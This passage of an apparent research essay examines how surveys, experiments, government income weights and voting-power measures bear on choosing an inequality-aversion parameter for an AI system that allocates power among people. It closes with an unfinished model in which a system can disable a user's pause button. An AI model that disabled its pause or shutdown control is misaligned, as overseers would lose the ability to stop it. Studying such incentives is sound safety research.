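More people opposed the transfer than supported it in every version, and about a third could not say. Pirttilä and Uusitalo conclude from the first question that the median ε is below 0.5, which would mean a ξ below −0.5, and from the second that it is above 3, which would mean a ξ above 2. People's answers to the two questions were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.08. Of the 505 people who opposed the transfer, 63% preferred the more equal wages.

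Neither figure seems to measure a stable trade-off between gains to the rich and gains to the poor. Support for the transfer fell by only six percentage points as the amount arriving fell from €50 to €1.50, so many respondents were probably just saying whether they liked such taxes. In the last version of the wage question, the less equal scale would pay a low earner €1,540 instead of €1,570, a middle earner €2,580 instead of €2,340 and a high earner €4,340 instead of €3,480. If these three earners were the whole population, that scale would rank higher for every ε up to about 5.2. Most respondents still rejected it, so an estimate of "above 3" may be too cautious.

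Pirttilä and Uusitalo suggest that people may support fair wages but not unconditional transfers to those who do not work. Schokkaert and Tarroux add that respondents may have favored the status quo, since the tax would change current incomes, while the more equal wage scale resembled the existing one. Either explanation would matter for an AI system. For example, someone might object to taking meeting rooms from the manager but want any new rooms to go to the trainee. No value of ξ can represent that attitude in Heitzig and Potham's formula, because the score depends only on the resulting distribution, not on who had the rooms before.

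### Numbers that look comparable and are not

Some published estimates use a different scale. For *Specific Egalitarianism?* (2024), Costa-Font and Cowell surveyed about 2,000 people in England in 2016 and about as many in 2017. They asked which of two societies would be better for an imaginary grandchild, without saying what position the grandchild would have. The 2025 published version reports average inequality aversion of about 0.8 for health and between 0.8 and 1.5 for income.

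The 0.8 is on a different scale from Atkinson's ε, so it should not be read as an ε below 1. It is the percentage of income that someone would give up to reduce inequality by 1%, where inequality is the standard deviation divided by the mean. In one of their questions, incomes range from £20,000 to £100,000 in the first society and from £30,000 to £70,000 in the second. Someone who finds the two equally good has a value of 0.36 on this scale. If incomes are spread evenly over each range, as Costa-Font and Cowell assume, the same person has an Atkinson ε of about 2.7.

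The answers also clustered at the two extremes, with many respondents strongly averse to inequality and many others strongly in favor of it. Hurley and colleagues (2020) found a similar split in Ontario. A designer who used the average would therefore be choosing a value that hardly any respondents held.

Health studies show a related problem with ε. Robson, Asaria and colleagues (2016), in *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England*, told 244 people that the poorest fifth of the population could expect 62 years in full health and the richest fifth 74. Respondents chose seven times between two programs. Program A always gave the richest fifth seven more years and the poorest fifth three. Program B always gave the richest fifth three more years, while the poorest fifth gained eight in the first choice and gradually fewer in later ones.

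The median ε was 10.95. Someone with this value switches when program B gives the poor about 3.5 years, and would accept four fewer years for the rich in exchange for half a year more for the poor. At the initial levels of health, a small gain for the poorest fifth counts 6.95 times as much as the same gain for the richest fifth.

If we used the survey's 10.95 directly as ε, ξ would be 9.95, and an extra option would count about eight billion times as much for the trainee as for the manager, who has eight times as many options. The number is so high because the rich have only 19% more healthy years than the poor, and it takes a very large exponent to turn such a small gap into a weight of seven. If people instead wanted to give the trainee that same weight of seven relative to the manager, ε would be 0.93 and ξ about −0.07. The survey doesn't show whether people care about the exponent or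 the weight, and a designer would get opposite results from the two readings.

Answers also change when people think longer. Robson and colleagues showed respondents a video with arguments for different views, and they list this as one possible reason their estimate differs from the 28.9 found in an earlier study by Dolan and Tsuchiya. Even after the video, 27% of respondents chose the more equal program when it gave everyone, including the poor, less than the alternative did. No ε can represent that choice, because under every ε it is worse for everyone to have less.

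### Deciding for others and deciding behind a veil

An AI system that allocates power is more like an outside decision-maker than a taxpayer. Hong and colleagues (2015), whose experiment Schokkaert and Tarroux describe, had participants act as outside decision-makers. Each participant divided money between two other people twenty times, and giving to one of them cost up to ten times as much as giving to the other. The median answer corresponds to an exponent p of about 0.17, so ε is 0.83 and ξ is −0.17. Only about 20% of participants had a negative p, which the transfer principle requires when applied to bits.

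In an experiment by Müller and Renes (2017), a large and varied group of Germans acted as planners. Half chose the equal allocation, 40% chose the one that was best for the worst-off person, and only 10% maximized the total.

Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020), in *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, studied a question more relevant to designing an AI assistant. For each of 20 sets of four drinks, participants saw numbers showing how much each of two hotel guests would enjoy each drink, then chose one drink for both guests. A human manager served the drink in one version, and a robot served it in another. Gates and colleagues compared four rules: maximize the guests' total enjoyment, help the worse-off guest, reduce the gap between them, or please one guest as much as possible.

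Maximin, or helping the worse-off guest, best described 83% of participants when the manager was human and 63% when it was a robot. Each group had about 35 people, and the differences between versions were not statistically significant.

This result is consistent with some finite values of ε, because a moderate value often leads to the same choice as maximin. In the example that Gates and colleagues print, the drinks give the two guests scores of 3 and 4, 5 and 8, 4 and 11, or 2 and 12. Maximin selects 5 and 8, and so does every ε above about 1.5. If the scores were counts of options, ξ would only have to exceed about 0.5 to select the same drink. A further experiment could have distinguished maximin from a moderate ε by offering drinks that were slightly worse for one guest and much better for the other.

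In Gates and colleagues' second experiment, participants served the same guests two or three drinks in a row. Maximin described their choices better when applied to each guest's total enjoyment than when applied to each drink separately. Among the 24 participants who served two drinks, it best described 87% on the totals, against 58% for the first drink and 46% for the second. The sample was small, but these participants seem to have added up each guest's enjoyment over time before comparing guests, the reverse of the order in Heitzig and Potham's formula.

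#### What a veil of ignorance adds

The philosopher John Rawls proposed that people should choose principles of justice behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing their position in society. He thought they would choose maximin. The economist John Harsanyi used a similar device to argue for maximizing the sum.

Experiments give Rawls limited support. When Gates and colleagues told participants that they were one of the two guests but not which one, maximin best described 48% of them. Some participants spoke of gambling or playing safe instead of fairness. Amiel and co-workers (2009), in a study that Schokkaert and Tarroux summarize, likewise found that people mostly followed the transfer principle more closely as outside observers than behind a veil of ignorance, though students in Israel were an exception.

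*Using the Veil of Ignorance to Align AI Systems with Principles of Justice* (Weidinger et al., 2023) found that the veil made people more egalitarian. Participants chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help a group whose members had unequal advantages. Those who did not know their own position more often told the assistant to help the worst-off. This result is compatible with that of Gates and colleagues because they compared the veil with a neutral decision-maker, while Weidinger and colleagues compared it with people who knew what they stood to gain. Even if the veil removes self-interest, it can introduce attitudes to risk. Neither experiment gives a value of ε, because participants chose among only a few fixed rules.

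Schokkaert and Tarroux describe an experiment by Heufer and colleagues (2018) that does estimate a parameter. In it, 92 participants at Xiamen University divided money 40 times behind a veil of ignorance and 40 times between the good and bad outcomes of a gamble of their own. The median parameter was 1.16 behind the veil, or ξ = 0.16, and 1.04 for the gambles. For 51 participants, the researchers could not distinguish the two kinds of decision. Most of the 1.16 therefore seems to reflect participants' caution about their own prospects.

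An experiment by Schildberg-Hörisch (2010) with 167 participants in Mannheim gave a lower figure. One person had 12 units and could send some to another, who received half of what was sent. Participants sent 3.5 units on average when they didn't know which person they would be, 3.1 when they faced the same numbers as a gamble that affected only themselves, and 1.6 when they knew they had the money. Someone who sent 3.5 in the first case would have an ε of about 0.44. Maximin would mean sending 8, leaving both people with 4, and 14% of participants had maximin preferences.

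Groups that discuss how to distribute income often choose to maximize the average subject to a guaranteed minimum. In experiments by Frohlich and colleagues (1987), 25 of 27 groups agreed on this principle. It is close to the view that everyone should have enough, and a constant inequality-aversion parameter ξ cannot reproduce it.

Participants also disagree about whether chances or outcomes should be equal. In an experiment by Cettolin and Riedl (2016), where one of two recipients faced a risk, 43% of the 90 decision-makers equalized expected payments and 14% equalized final payments. Suppose an AI system tosses a coin to decide which of two people gets 16 options and which gets 2. If it scores each outcome and averages the scores, the coin toss gets the same score as giving the 16 options to a person chosen in advance. Many of the 43% would probably call the coin toss fairer.

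### Questions about power itself

These estimates concern money, healthy years and drinks, not power, but experiments on decision rights come closer. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz found that people would sacrifice some expected earnings to keep the right to decide for themselves. This supports measuring power separately from the outcomes people obtain with it. However, how much people value their own control does not show how they would trade one person's control against another's, so the finding cannot be used to estimate ε.

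Researchers could get part of the answer from a variant that measures how much people would pay to go from 2 options to 4 and from 16 to 32. If people would pay the same for both, the declining value of extra options would support ξ = 0, even before adding any concern for the weak.

To estimate the full parameter, researchers would have to ask people to judge unequal distributions of power among others. They could describe the office and ask whether the assistant should help the manager or instead help the analyst and the trainee. Respondents would need to see actual jobs, rooms or permissions, since "one bit" means little to most people and measuring power in bits rather than options can change the answer. The Finnish results also suggest asking about both losing existing power and allocating new power.

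### Learning the exponent from judgments

Once people have judged enough pairs of distributions, an algorithm can search for the exponent that best fits their answers. Suppose a respondent compares the office where people have 16, 4 and 2 options with one where everyone has 4. The two rank equally at ξ ≈ 0.69, so the respondent's ξ is higher if they prefer the equal office and lower if they prefer the original. The next question can give the equal office a different number of options, chosen so that the answer halves the remaining range of ξ. If ξ is between −1 and 3, six consistent answers are enough to locate it to within 0.1.

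Real judgments may come from past decisions that nobody selected for this purpose. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, prove how many random comparisons suffice in that case. If everyone counts equally, the number grows with the logarithm of the number of people, so going from a thousand people to a million roughly doubles it. The number of people matters because two large distributions can swap ranks several times as p changes, so one answer may rule out several separate ranges of p instead of everything above or below a single value.

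If the algorithm must also learn how much weight to give each person, the requirement grows with d log d, and the same step multiplies it by about 2,000. Heitzig and Potham's anonymity axiom gives everyone the same weight, so the algorithm doesn't have to learn the weights.

If respondents give the wrong answer with probability ρ, the required number grows by a further factor of 1/(1 − 2ρ)², which is about 1.6 for an error rate of 10%, 4 for 25% and 25 for 40%. These results guarantee accurate predictions of further judgments of the same kind, but not a precise estimate of the exponent.

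Pardeshi and colleagues tested their method with data from a US nonprofit that distributes donated food. An earlier project had modeled how 18 donors, volunteers, staff members and recipient organizations valued each possible destination. Pardeshi and colleagues set the exponent themselves, generated noisy comparisons from it and checked whether the algorithm could recover it. The comparisons were therefore simulated, although the valuations came from real people.

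The algorithm recovered the exponent less consistently at p = −1.62 than at p = 1.62. The researchers suggest this may be because changing p alters the fit less when p is negative. Similarly, in the office example, moving p from 1 to 0 lowers the score by about 2.3 options, but moving it from −1 to −2 lowers it by only 0.6. The exponent is therefore harder to learn in the range that Heitzig and Potham require. Errors in it may not affect many everyday choices, but they can matter for the strongest protections, such as the one for a person's last binary choice.

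The method returns an exponent even when no exponent fits a person's judgments, as with people who reject the transfer principle. So a designer should check how well the best exponent predicts answers that were not used to fit it, and compare its predictions with those of rival formulas such as the Gini.

### Whether majority attitudes could justify a value

The estimates lead to different actions even in the simple choice between the assistant's two projects, because the projects' ranking reverses at ξ ≈ 0.24. The table converts each ε on the assumption that people treat options as they treat the good in the study.

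| Study | Task | Median ε | Implied ξ | Project the assistant would choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amiel and colleagues | leaky bucket, students | 0.1–0.2 | −0.9 to −0.8 | help the manager |
| Pirttilä and Uusitalo | leaky bucket, Finnish public | below 0.5 | below −0.5 | help the manager |
| Hong and colleagues | dividing money between others | 0.83 | −0.17 | help the manager |
| Heufer and colleagues | dividing money behind a veil | 1.16 | 0.16 | help the manager |
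| Pirttilä and Uusitalo | wage scales, Finnish public | above 3 | above 2 | help the analyst and the trainee |
| Robson and colleagues | years in full health | 10.95 | 9.95 | help the analyst and the trainee |

The estimates in the first three rows are also too low for the transfer principle on bits, which requires ε above 1. A designer could respond that people were judging money and would be more protective of power. That may be true, but then the high estimates can't be used as support either. Anyone who does apply these estimates to power has to count the low ones as evidence against applying the principle to bits.

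Schokkaert and Tarroux give two reasons to study majority opinion about justice, though they do not think majority support makes a view right. First, a democratic government can hardly carry out a policy without enough public support. Second, theorists who test principles only against their own intuitions may be biased, especially if they are well-paid professors. The second reason applies fairly strongly to AI developers, who are also a small and unrepresentative group.

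Inequality aversion is partly meant to protect people whom others might outvote. If most people would let the powerful gain at the expense of a weak minority, that is a poor reason for an AI system to do so. A survey could still reasonably limit a developer's choice of ξ. For example, the developer might have to publicly justify any value that most respondents would find far too low or too high.

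Many people accept inequality that results from effort but object to inequality that results from luck, a distinction that Heitzig and Potham's formula ignores. Survey answers also depend on how much inequality people believe exists. Schokkaert and Tarroux describe a study by Kuhn (2013) in which East Germans wanted more redistribution than West Germans. Both groups wanted the same level of wage inequality, but East Germans believed that actual inequality was higher. A survey that asked whether an AI system should make power more equal could measure such beliefs instead of ξ, unless it told respondents how much power each person had.

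## The values governments and voting bodies use

Surveys and experiments produced median values of ε from about 0.1 to almost 11. Despite this spread, governments that weigh gains for poor people against gains for rich people have chosen values between 1 and 1.5. For power, that range would mean a ξ between 0 and 0.5, well below the ξ = 1 that Heitzig and Potham used in 2025.

### Income weights in Britain and the United States

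British officials compare public projects using the Treasury's guide to costs and benefits, known as the Green Book. In the February 2026 edition, HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), each income group gets the weight

(national median income / group's median income)^1.3.

An extra £1,000 then counts as about £2,460 for a group with half the median income and about £410 for a group with twice the median. The exponent plays the role of ε, so it corresponds to ξ = 0.3. The Treasury describes it as an estimate of the *elasticity of marginal utility*, the rate at which an extra pound becomes less useful as income rises. It bases the estimate on a review of international evidence.

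The same elasticity helps to set the discount rate, which reduces the value of future benefits. People will probably be richer in the future, so an extra pound should do less for them. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), also from February, kept the elasticity of 1.0 from the 2003 edition, although it also listed published estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. Leaving aside the other reasons for discounting, the Treasury therefore counted a pound for someone half as rich as another person about 2.5 times as much if the two lived at the same time, but only twice as much if they lived decades apart.

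Freeman and Groom's independent *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026) for the Treasury recommended an exponent of 1.25 for both discounting and income weights. They considered values from 1 to 1.5 plausible for Britain and proposed a single number partly for simplicity. The University of York (2026) reports that ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and cut the headline discount rate from 3.5% to 3%. Its announcement gives no new exponent for the income weights. HM Treasury revised the Green Book's approach to discounting in October 2026.

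The US Office of Management and Budget's Circular A-4 tells federal agencies how to analyze regulations. The November 2023 version offered agencies income weights of the same form as Britain's, with ε = 1.4, which Fraas, Graham and colleagues (2025) describe as a new option in *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation*. With this exponent, preventing $1 million of flood damage to households with half the median income ranks above preventing $6.9 million of damage to households with twice the median. *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's Social Welfare Function* argues that using the weights for property losses could be very inefficient.

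The weights lasted until early 2025. Kenkel, who had commented on the draft, reports that an executive order rescinded the 2023 circular and reinstated the 2003 version, which has no such weights. The order followed a change of government, not new evidence about marginal utility.

| Official source | ε | ξ | Weight at half the median income |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK discounting guidance, February 2026 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
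| Freeman and Groom's recommendation | 1.25 | 0.25 | 2.4 |
| UK income weights, February 2026 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| US Circular A-4, 2023 (withdrawn) | 1.4 | 0.4 | 2.6 |

The weights in the last column are similar, but these exponents would not all lead to the same action if applied to power. In the office, the ranking of the assistant's two projects reverses at ξ ≈ 0.24, so the assistant would favor the manager at ε = 1 and, by a tiny margin, the analyst and the trainee at ε = 1.25. None of the four values would prevent the system from taking away a person's last binary choice. At ξ = 0.3, the system would leave Ana with a single option if that raised Ben from 2 options to 5.

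### An exponent estimated for money

In the technical annexes to *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, Freeman and Groom write the benefit that a person gets from consumption c as

U = (c^(1−μ) − 1) / (1 − μ),

or as ln c when μ = 1, where μ is the elasticity. If everyone has this same function, adding up U ranks distributions of consumption exactly as a generalized mean with exponent 1 − μ does. So an ε of 1.3 can follow from simply adding up people's benefits, with no moral preference for equality, and it carries over to power only if extra options lose their value as fast as extra money does.

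The Treasury did not apply the elasticity to every good. Its February guidance discounted health benefits at 1.5% a year instead of 3.5%, because an extra year of life does not become less valuable as people's incomes rise. Freeman and Groom recommend abolishing the separate rate and converting health into money before discounting. They expect almost the same result if the value of health grows by 2% a year. Power might resemble health more than money in this respect, since a higher income does not obviously make it less important to choose one's job or home.

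### The United Nations index and the boundary at ξ = 0

The UN Development Programme's Human Development Index combines national scores for health, education and income. Since 2010 the Programme has also published an inequality-adjusted version, which lowers each score by Atkinson's measure with ε = 1. This measure is the proportional gap between the ordinary mean and the geometric mean. The same adjustment would lower the office's average of 7.3 options by 31%, to 5.0.

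Applied to options, ε = 1 gives ξ = 0, which means summing everyone's bits. This value is the lower boundary of the range that Heitzig and Potham's axioms allow, but the range excludes it.

The ordinary index combines health, education and income with a geometric mean. Setting ε = 1 means using a geometric mean across people too, which has the advantage that the result is the same whether we average over people or over the three areas first. But the result then cannot show whether the same people do badly in all three areas, a limitation the Programme acknowledges.

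The sum of bits has the same limitation. Suppose Ana can choose among 8 jobs and 8 homes, while Ben has 2 of each. Ana has 64 combinations and Ben has 4. If they exchanged their access to homes, each would have 16. The geometric mean is 16 in both cases, so ξ = 0 ranks them equally. At ξ = 1, the score is 7.5 before the exchange and 16 after it. A designer who minds when the same person lacks choice in every area of life therefore has a reason to go above the UN's value, though the example doesn't show how far.

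A geometric mean is also zero if anyone has nothing. The Programme avoids this in education by adding one year to everyone's schooling before it calculates inequality. Heitzig and Potham require that the present state always fulfill some goal, which has a similar effect because it keeps X from falling below 1. Both technical adjustments partly determine how much the worst-off people count.

### Equal votes and unequal voting power

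Elections distribute a form of power directly. Under equal suffrage, every adult citizen has one vote, and nobody has to choose an inequality-aversion parameter. If the number of votes is fixed, every ε above 0 ranks equal shares first, so equal suffrage provides no evidence for any particular one of these values.

Equal votes are neither necessary nor sufficient for equal influence. Suppose three parties hold 50, 49 and 1 of the 100 seats on a council, and a proposal needs 51 votes. The largest party can pass a proposal with either of the others, but the two smaller parties together have only 50 votes. The party with one seat therefore has the same power to pass proposals as the party with 49.

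The *Banzhaf measure* is the probability that one member's vote changes the result, assuming that every other member is equally likely to vote yes or no. The largest party's vote matters unless both others vote no, so its measure is 3/4. Each smaller party's vote matters only if the largest party votes yes and the other small party votes no, so each has a measure of 1/4. The British scientist Lionel Penrose proposed the idea in 1946, and the American lawyer John Banzhaf developed it independently in 1965.

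Under any voting rule, if a party's only two possible goals are for a proposal to pass and for it to fail, and ζ = 1, its effective number of goals, X, is exactly 1 plus its Banzhaf measure. For example, if the party with one seat votes yes, the proposal passes with probability 1/2, and if it votes no, the proposal fails with probability 3/4. X is therefore 1/2 + 3/4 = 1.25, and the Banzhaf measure is 0.25. The measure is a special case of individual power for a single decision, as long as the other voters vote independently and are equally likely to vote yes or no.

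#### Citizens represented by states

Penrose considered assemblies where each country has one representative. In a country of N people who vote independently and at random, the chance that one person's vote breaks a tie is about √(2/(πN)). A citizen of a country with 9 million voters is therefore a third as likely to break a tie as a citizen of a country with 1 million. For citizens of both countries to have equal power, the larger country's representative should have three times as much voting power as the smaller country's, not nine times.

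This *square-root rule* depends heavily on the assumption of random voting. In 2004, the statistician Andrew Gelman and two colleagues tested it on American and European elections and found that the chance of casting a decisive vote falls roughly in proportion to N, not its square root. By their figures, the larger country should have nine times as much power. So people who agree that citizens should have equal power can still support very different rules.

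*Inequality among EU citizens in the EU's Council decision procedure* (Laruelle and Valenciano, 2002) applied measures of income inequality to voting power in the Council of the EU, where ministers from the member states vote on laws. The Council's first voting rule, from 1958, shows how much the measured inequality can depend on the parameter. France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal from the European Commission needed 12 of the 17 votes. The other countries all had even numbers of votes, so they could never total exactly 11, and Luxembourg's vote could never change the outcome.

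The Banzhaf measure is 5/16 for each large country, 3/16 each for Belgium and the Netherlands, and 0 for Luxembourg. A citizen's power is their country's measure multiplied by their chance of deciding the country's vote under Penrose's assumption. Atkinson's measure of inequality in this power is below 0.5% at ε = 0.5. It is 100% at ε = 1 or more, because about 300,000 Luxembourgers, out of about 168 million people, had no voting power.

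Under X with ζ = 1, these citizens each have between 1 and about 1.00005 effective goals, so they are almost perfectly equal at any moderate ξ. The results differ because the Banzhaf measure starts at 0 for someone whose vote never matters, while X starts at 1, since even that person sometimes gets the result they want.

A vote adds very little to a person's measured power. In an electorate of a million, gaining the vote raises X from 1 to about 1.0008 on a single question, or by about 0.001 bits, while going from one job offer to two adds a whole bit. Many people would still consider it a much greater wrong to deny someone the vote than a second job offer, because being denied the vote marks a person as inferior. A designer who agrees would have to protect equal votes separately, since raising ξ within any reasonable range would not protect them.

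#### Seats in the European Parliament

The EU deliberately departs from equal representation in the European Parliament. Its treaties give each country between 6 and 96 seats and require *degressive proportionality*, which means larger countries get more seats but fewer per person. In the 2024–2029 Parliament, Germany has 96 seats for about 84 million people and Malta has 6 for just over half a million. A Maltese citizen therefore has nearly ten times as much representation as a German one.

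If we divide each member state's share of the European Parliament's 720 seats by its 2023 population, Atkinson's measure of inequality among citizens is about 6% at ε = 1 and 10% at ε = 2. The EU has accepted this much inequality, but we can't infer from that how averse to inequality it is, because with a fixed number of seats, every ε above 0 ranks a proportional allocation first, apart from rounding. Someone who prefers the actual allocation must care about something other than individual shares, such as the standing of small countries or their ability to send members from more than one party.

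Bargaining also affects the rules. In 2007 Poland wanted square-root weights in the EU Council, which would have helped it relative to Germany. The other governments preferred a rule that counts both the number of countries in favor and their total population. The result reflects what these governments could agree on, and few of them were judging as impartial outsiders.

### How officials choose and use a parameter

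Official income weights involve judgment too. In the annexes to their review, Freeman and Groom cite earlier research that government decisions about discounting depend directly on who writes the guidance. They also explain that there is no objective way to weigh the different kinds of evidence about the correct rate, because nobody observes that rate, even in hindsight. Kenkel similarly remarks that a committee with backgrounds in economics, law and politics wrote the draft of the American circular.

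The two governments drew on the same kind of evidence about the same good, so the narrow range from 1 to 1.5 does not reflect two independent judgments about equality. The range still suggests that officials would find it hard to defend an ε of 0.1 or 11 for income, and a developer who proposed an extreme value for power might face similar resistance.

How governments choose and use these numbers may help a designer more than the numbers themselves. Freeman and Groom consulted officials and academics, published a plausible range for each parameter alongside their recommendation, and proposed a review at least every five years. An AI developer could do the same for ξ.

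British officials must present their results both with and without income weights, and ministers then decide how much the weights should matter. An AI system that maximizes P decides directly from the weighted score. A developer could keep a similar check by having the system calculate its preferred action at several values of ξ and ask a person to decide whenever the actions differ.

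## How an AI system's best choice changes with the parameter

If a developer has an AI system calculate its preferred action at several values of ξ, the result will change for some decisions but not for others. Small models that we can solve exactly show which decisions depend on ξ, including some that affect only one person.

### Choices on which every ξ agrees

Suppose the assistant could turn the office with 16, 4 and 2 options into one with 8, 4 and 4. In bits, the running totals from the weakest person upwards go from 1, 3 and 7 to 2, 4 and 7. Two totals rise and none falls, so the new office ranks higher by the generalized Lorenz criterion. It also ranks higher at every ξ above 0, although the total options fall from 22 to 16.

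This agreement follows from a theorem that Trannoy and Weymark (2007), in *Dominance Criteria for Critical-Level Generalized Utilitarianism*, credit to Kakwani and Shorrocks. For two groups of the same size, every running total of u is at least as high as that of v exactly when

Σ g(u_i) ≥ Σ g(v_i)

for every increasing concave function g. The theorem covers any quantity on a single scale, including negative amounts, so it applies to bits. Heitzig and Potham's −2^(−ξI) is one such function for each positive ξ.

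The running totals have to use amounts instead of shares. Bellù and Liberati (2005), in *Social Welfare Analysis of Income Distributions*, give an example with incomes of 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15, where a policy gives the middle person 2 more. The share of the two poorest people falls from 20% to 19.1%, so the ordinary Lorenz curves cross and don't rank the two distributions, even though nobody loses income. The first two running totals of income stay the same, and the last three rise by 2. A designer who monitored only people's shares of power would miss some improvements in the same way.

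Every ξ can also agree when the running totals cross. Compare a group with 2, 8, 32 and 32 options to one with 4, 4, 16 and 64. The totals in bits are 1, 4, 9 and 14 for the former and 2, 4, 8 and 14 for the latter, so the criterion cannot rank them. But if we write s for 2^(−ξ), the sum of X^(−ξ) is higher in the former group by

s(1 − s)²(1 − s³),

which is positive for every ξ above 0. The group with 4, 4, 16 and 64 options therefore always ranks higher. To get there from the other group, one bit moves down from a person with 3 bits to a person with 1, and another moves from one person with 5 bits to the other. Heitzig and Potham's formula always gives more weight to the transfer among the weaker pair. Atkinson (2008), in *More on the measurement of inequality*, an article written in 1973, uses third-order stochastic dominance to compare incomes when Lorenz curves cross. That criterion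 adds the same assumption, that a transfer matters more when it takes place lower down.

Testing only very small and very large values of ξ can miss changes in the ranking. When ξ is close to 0, the distribution with the most bits in total ranks highest, and when ξ is very large, the one whose weakest member has the most power does. If these are different distributions, the ranking must reverse somewhere in between. But even if the same distribution ranks highest at both extremes, another can rank higher in the middle. For example, an office whose members have 5, 8 and 4,096 options ranks above one whose members have 4, 64 and 64 when ξ is below about 0.30 or above about 1.62, but ranks below it between those values. A system that tested only ξ = 0.1 and ξ = 2 would rank the first office higher both times and miss that the second ranks higher at ξ = 1.

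### A reversal close to ξ = 1

Suppose one action would leave Ana with 1 bit of power and Ben with 10, and another would leave them with 2 bits each. The first action gives Ana 2 options and Ben 1,024, while the second gives them 4 each. At ξ = 0.5, the unequal outcome has an equally distributed equivalent of 7.3 options, well above 4, so the first action is better. At ξ = 1, that equivalent falls to 3.99 options, so the second action is slightly better.

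The order reverses at ξ ≈ 0.997 when Ben has 1,024 options in the unequal outcome. If he had 16 options, it would reverse at 0.69; with 32, at 0.88; and with a million, at 0.999997. The reversal point is always below 1, because at ξ = 1 no gain to Ben can outweigh Ana's loss of one bit relative to the equal outcome.

Setting ξ to exactly 1 therefore produces many near-ties in decisions where one person would lose about a bit and an equally powerful person would gain enormously. Small errors in the system's estimates can then determine which outcome it chooses. If the system estimates that Ana would lose 0.99 bits instead of 1, it chooses the unequal outcome. A designer who wants reliable protection against such trades should set ξ somewhat above the value at which protection begins.

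### Dividing a stock of resources

An AI system divides resources between two people, and m units give a person f(m) bits. If f is linear or concave, the equal split dominates in the generalized Lorenz sense, so the system shares equally at every ξ above 0. One can therefore infer very little about the system's ξ from equal sharing alone.

Heitzig and Potham (2025) also describe a more detailed model of what resources can do. The world has several yes-or-no features, each decided by a coin toss unless someone spends one unit of resources to fix it. Each possible goal is for a certain set of these features to turn out as desired. With four features and ζ = 2, a person with no units has 1.4 effective goals. One unit raises this to 5.8, two units to 11.1, three to 14.3 and four to 15. The gains in bits shrink from 2 for the first unit to 0.07 for the last. If two people share four units, giving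 them two each is best at every ξ above 0. This split is best even for a system that adds up options, since 11.1 + 11.1 exceeds both 14.3 + 5.8 and 15 + 1.4.

The parameter matters when resources are worth more in large quantities. Take f(m) = m² and a stock of one unit. Giving everything to one person gives that person 1 bit and the other none, or 2 options and 1. Equal shares give each person a quarter of a bit, or about 1.19 options. At ξ = 1 the unequal split scores 1.33 options, so Heitzig and Potham's system gives one person everything. Equal shares are better only if

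2 · 2^(−ξ/4) < 1 + 2^(−ξ),

which requires ξ to exceed about 3.52. No split in between is ever the best one. The allocation therefore stays at 100% and 0% as ξ rises from 1 to 3.5, and then jumps to 50% and 50%.

Even when ξ is above 3.52, giving everything to one person is still better than any split close to it. The square of a small number is tiny, so giving a small share of the stock to the person who has none does almost nothing for them, while the other person loses noticeably. A system that improved its plan only in small steps, as many trained agents do, could get stuck giving everything to one person at any ξ.

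The threshold also depends on how much power is at stake. Suppose power rises with the square of resources. If the whole stock is worth B bits to one person, half of it is worth B/4 bits, and equal shares are better once ξ exceeds about 3.52/B. This threshold is 0.88 for 4 bits and 0.35 for 10 bits. A system with ξ = 1 would therefore give the whole stock to one person if it were worth less than about 3.52 bits, and divide it equally if it were worth more. This seems defensible, since dividing a 1-bit stock would give each person only a quarter of a bit, which is hardly worth having.

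A small change in f can replace the jump with a gradual shift. Heitzig and Potham also consider f(m) = m² + 0.1 ln m, where a person's power falls without limit as their resources approach zero. At ξ = 1, the system gives about 14% of the stock to one person and 86% to the other. The smaller share rises to 20% at ξ ≈ 1.27, 30% at 1.50 and 40% at 1.58, and the shares are equal from about 1.60 upward. The logarithmic term reduces the ξ needed for equal shares by more than half. A designer who wants equal sharing would probably gain more from finding out what people can do with small amounts of the resource than from refining ξ.

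### Risks to a single person

With only one person, ξ cannot change which action gives the most power right now, because the score rises with X at every ξ. For example, Heitzig and Potham (2026) model a user who chooses the wrong command 10% of the time. If the system acts immediately, the user's capability for their actual goal is 0.891. It rises to 0.964 if the system asks for one confirmation, but falls to 0.958 if it asks for two, because asking takes time. A system that always takes the action that gives the most present power will therefore ask once, whatever its ξ.

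When the AI system takes the future into account, ξ affects its best choice through the product ξη, where η is the aversion to variation in power over time. Each moment adds a penalty of 2^(−ηP), which equals X^(−ξη) for one person.

In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham ask whether a robot should give its only user a pill that causes a permanent coma. The user has x effective goals while awake and 1 while in a coma. Owning the pill adds v, a number between 0 and 1, because going into a coma becomes one more thing the user can do. At each step, a user who has the pill takes it with probability p. If γ is the robot's discount factor and κ = ξη, their condition for providing the pill works out as

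p < [(1 − γ)/γ] · [x^(−κ) − (x + v)^(−κ)] / [1 − x^(−κ)].

The table gives the highest acceptable risk per step for x = 100, v = 0.5 and γ = 0.99. The last column applies the same formula to something more useful, such as a car that doubles the user's options to 200 but could permanently leave them with only one attainable goal.

| ξη | Coma pill | Car that doubles the user's options |
|---|---|---|
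| 0.5 | 1 in 360,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 20,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 3 | 1 in 6.7 billion | 1 in 110 million |

Raising the product from 1 to 2 makes the robot about 50 times stricter about the pill and 67 times stricter about the car. For comparison, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 lengthens the robot's time horizon roughly tenfold and makes it about 10 times stricter.

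Few people would object to a robot that withholds a coma pill, but more might object in the car example. A designer who raises ξ to protect weak people from the strong might find that the system has become much more paternalistic towards everyone. When ξη is 1 or more, it would also turn down the earlier gamble between 2 and N options on a user's behalf, even if the user would gladly accept it.

### The pause button

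The product ξη also affects whether people can switch the system off. In Heitzig and Potham's 2026 model, a user has y bits of power while the system is running and x bits while it is paused. A working pause button adds 1 bit in either state. At each step the user wants the system paused with probability p, and the system can disable the button.

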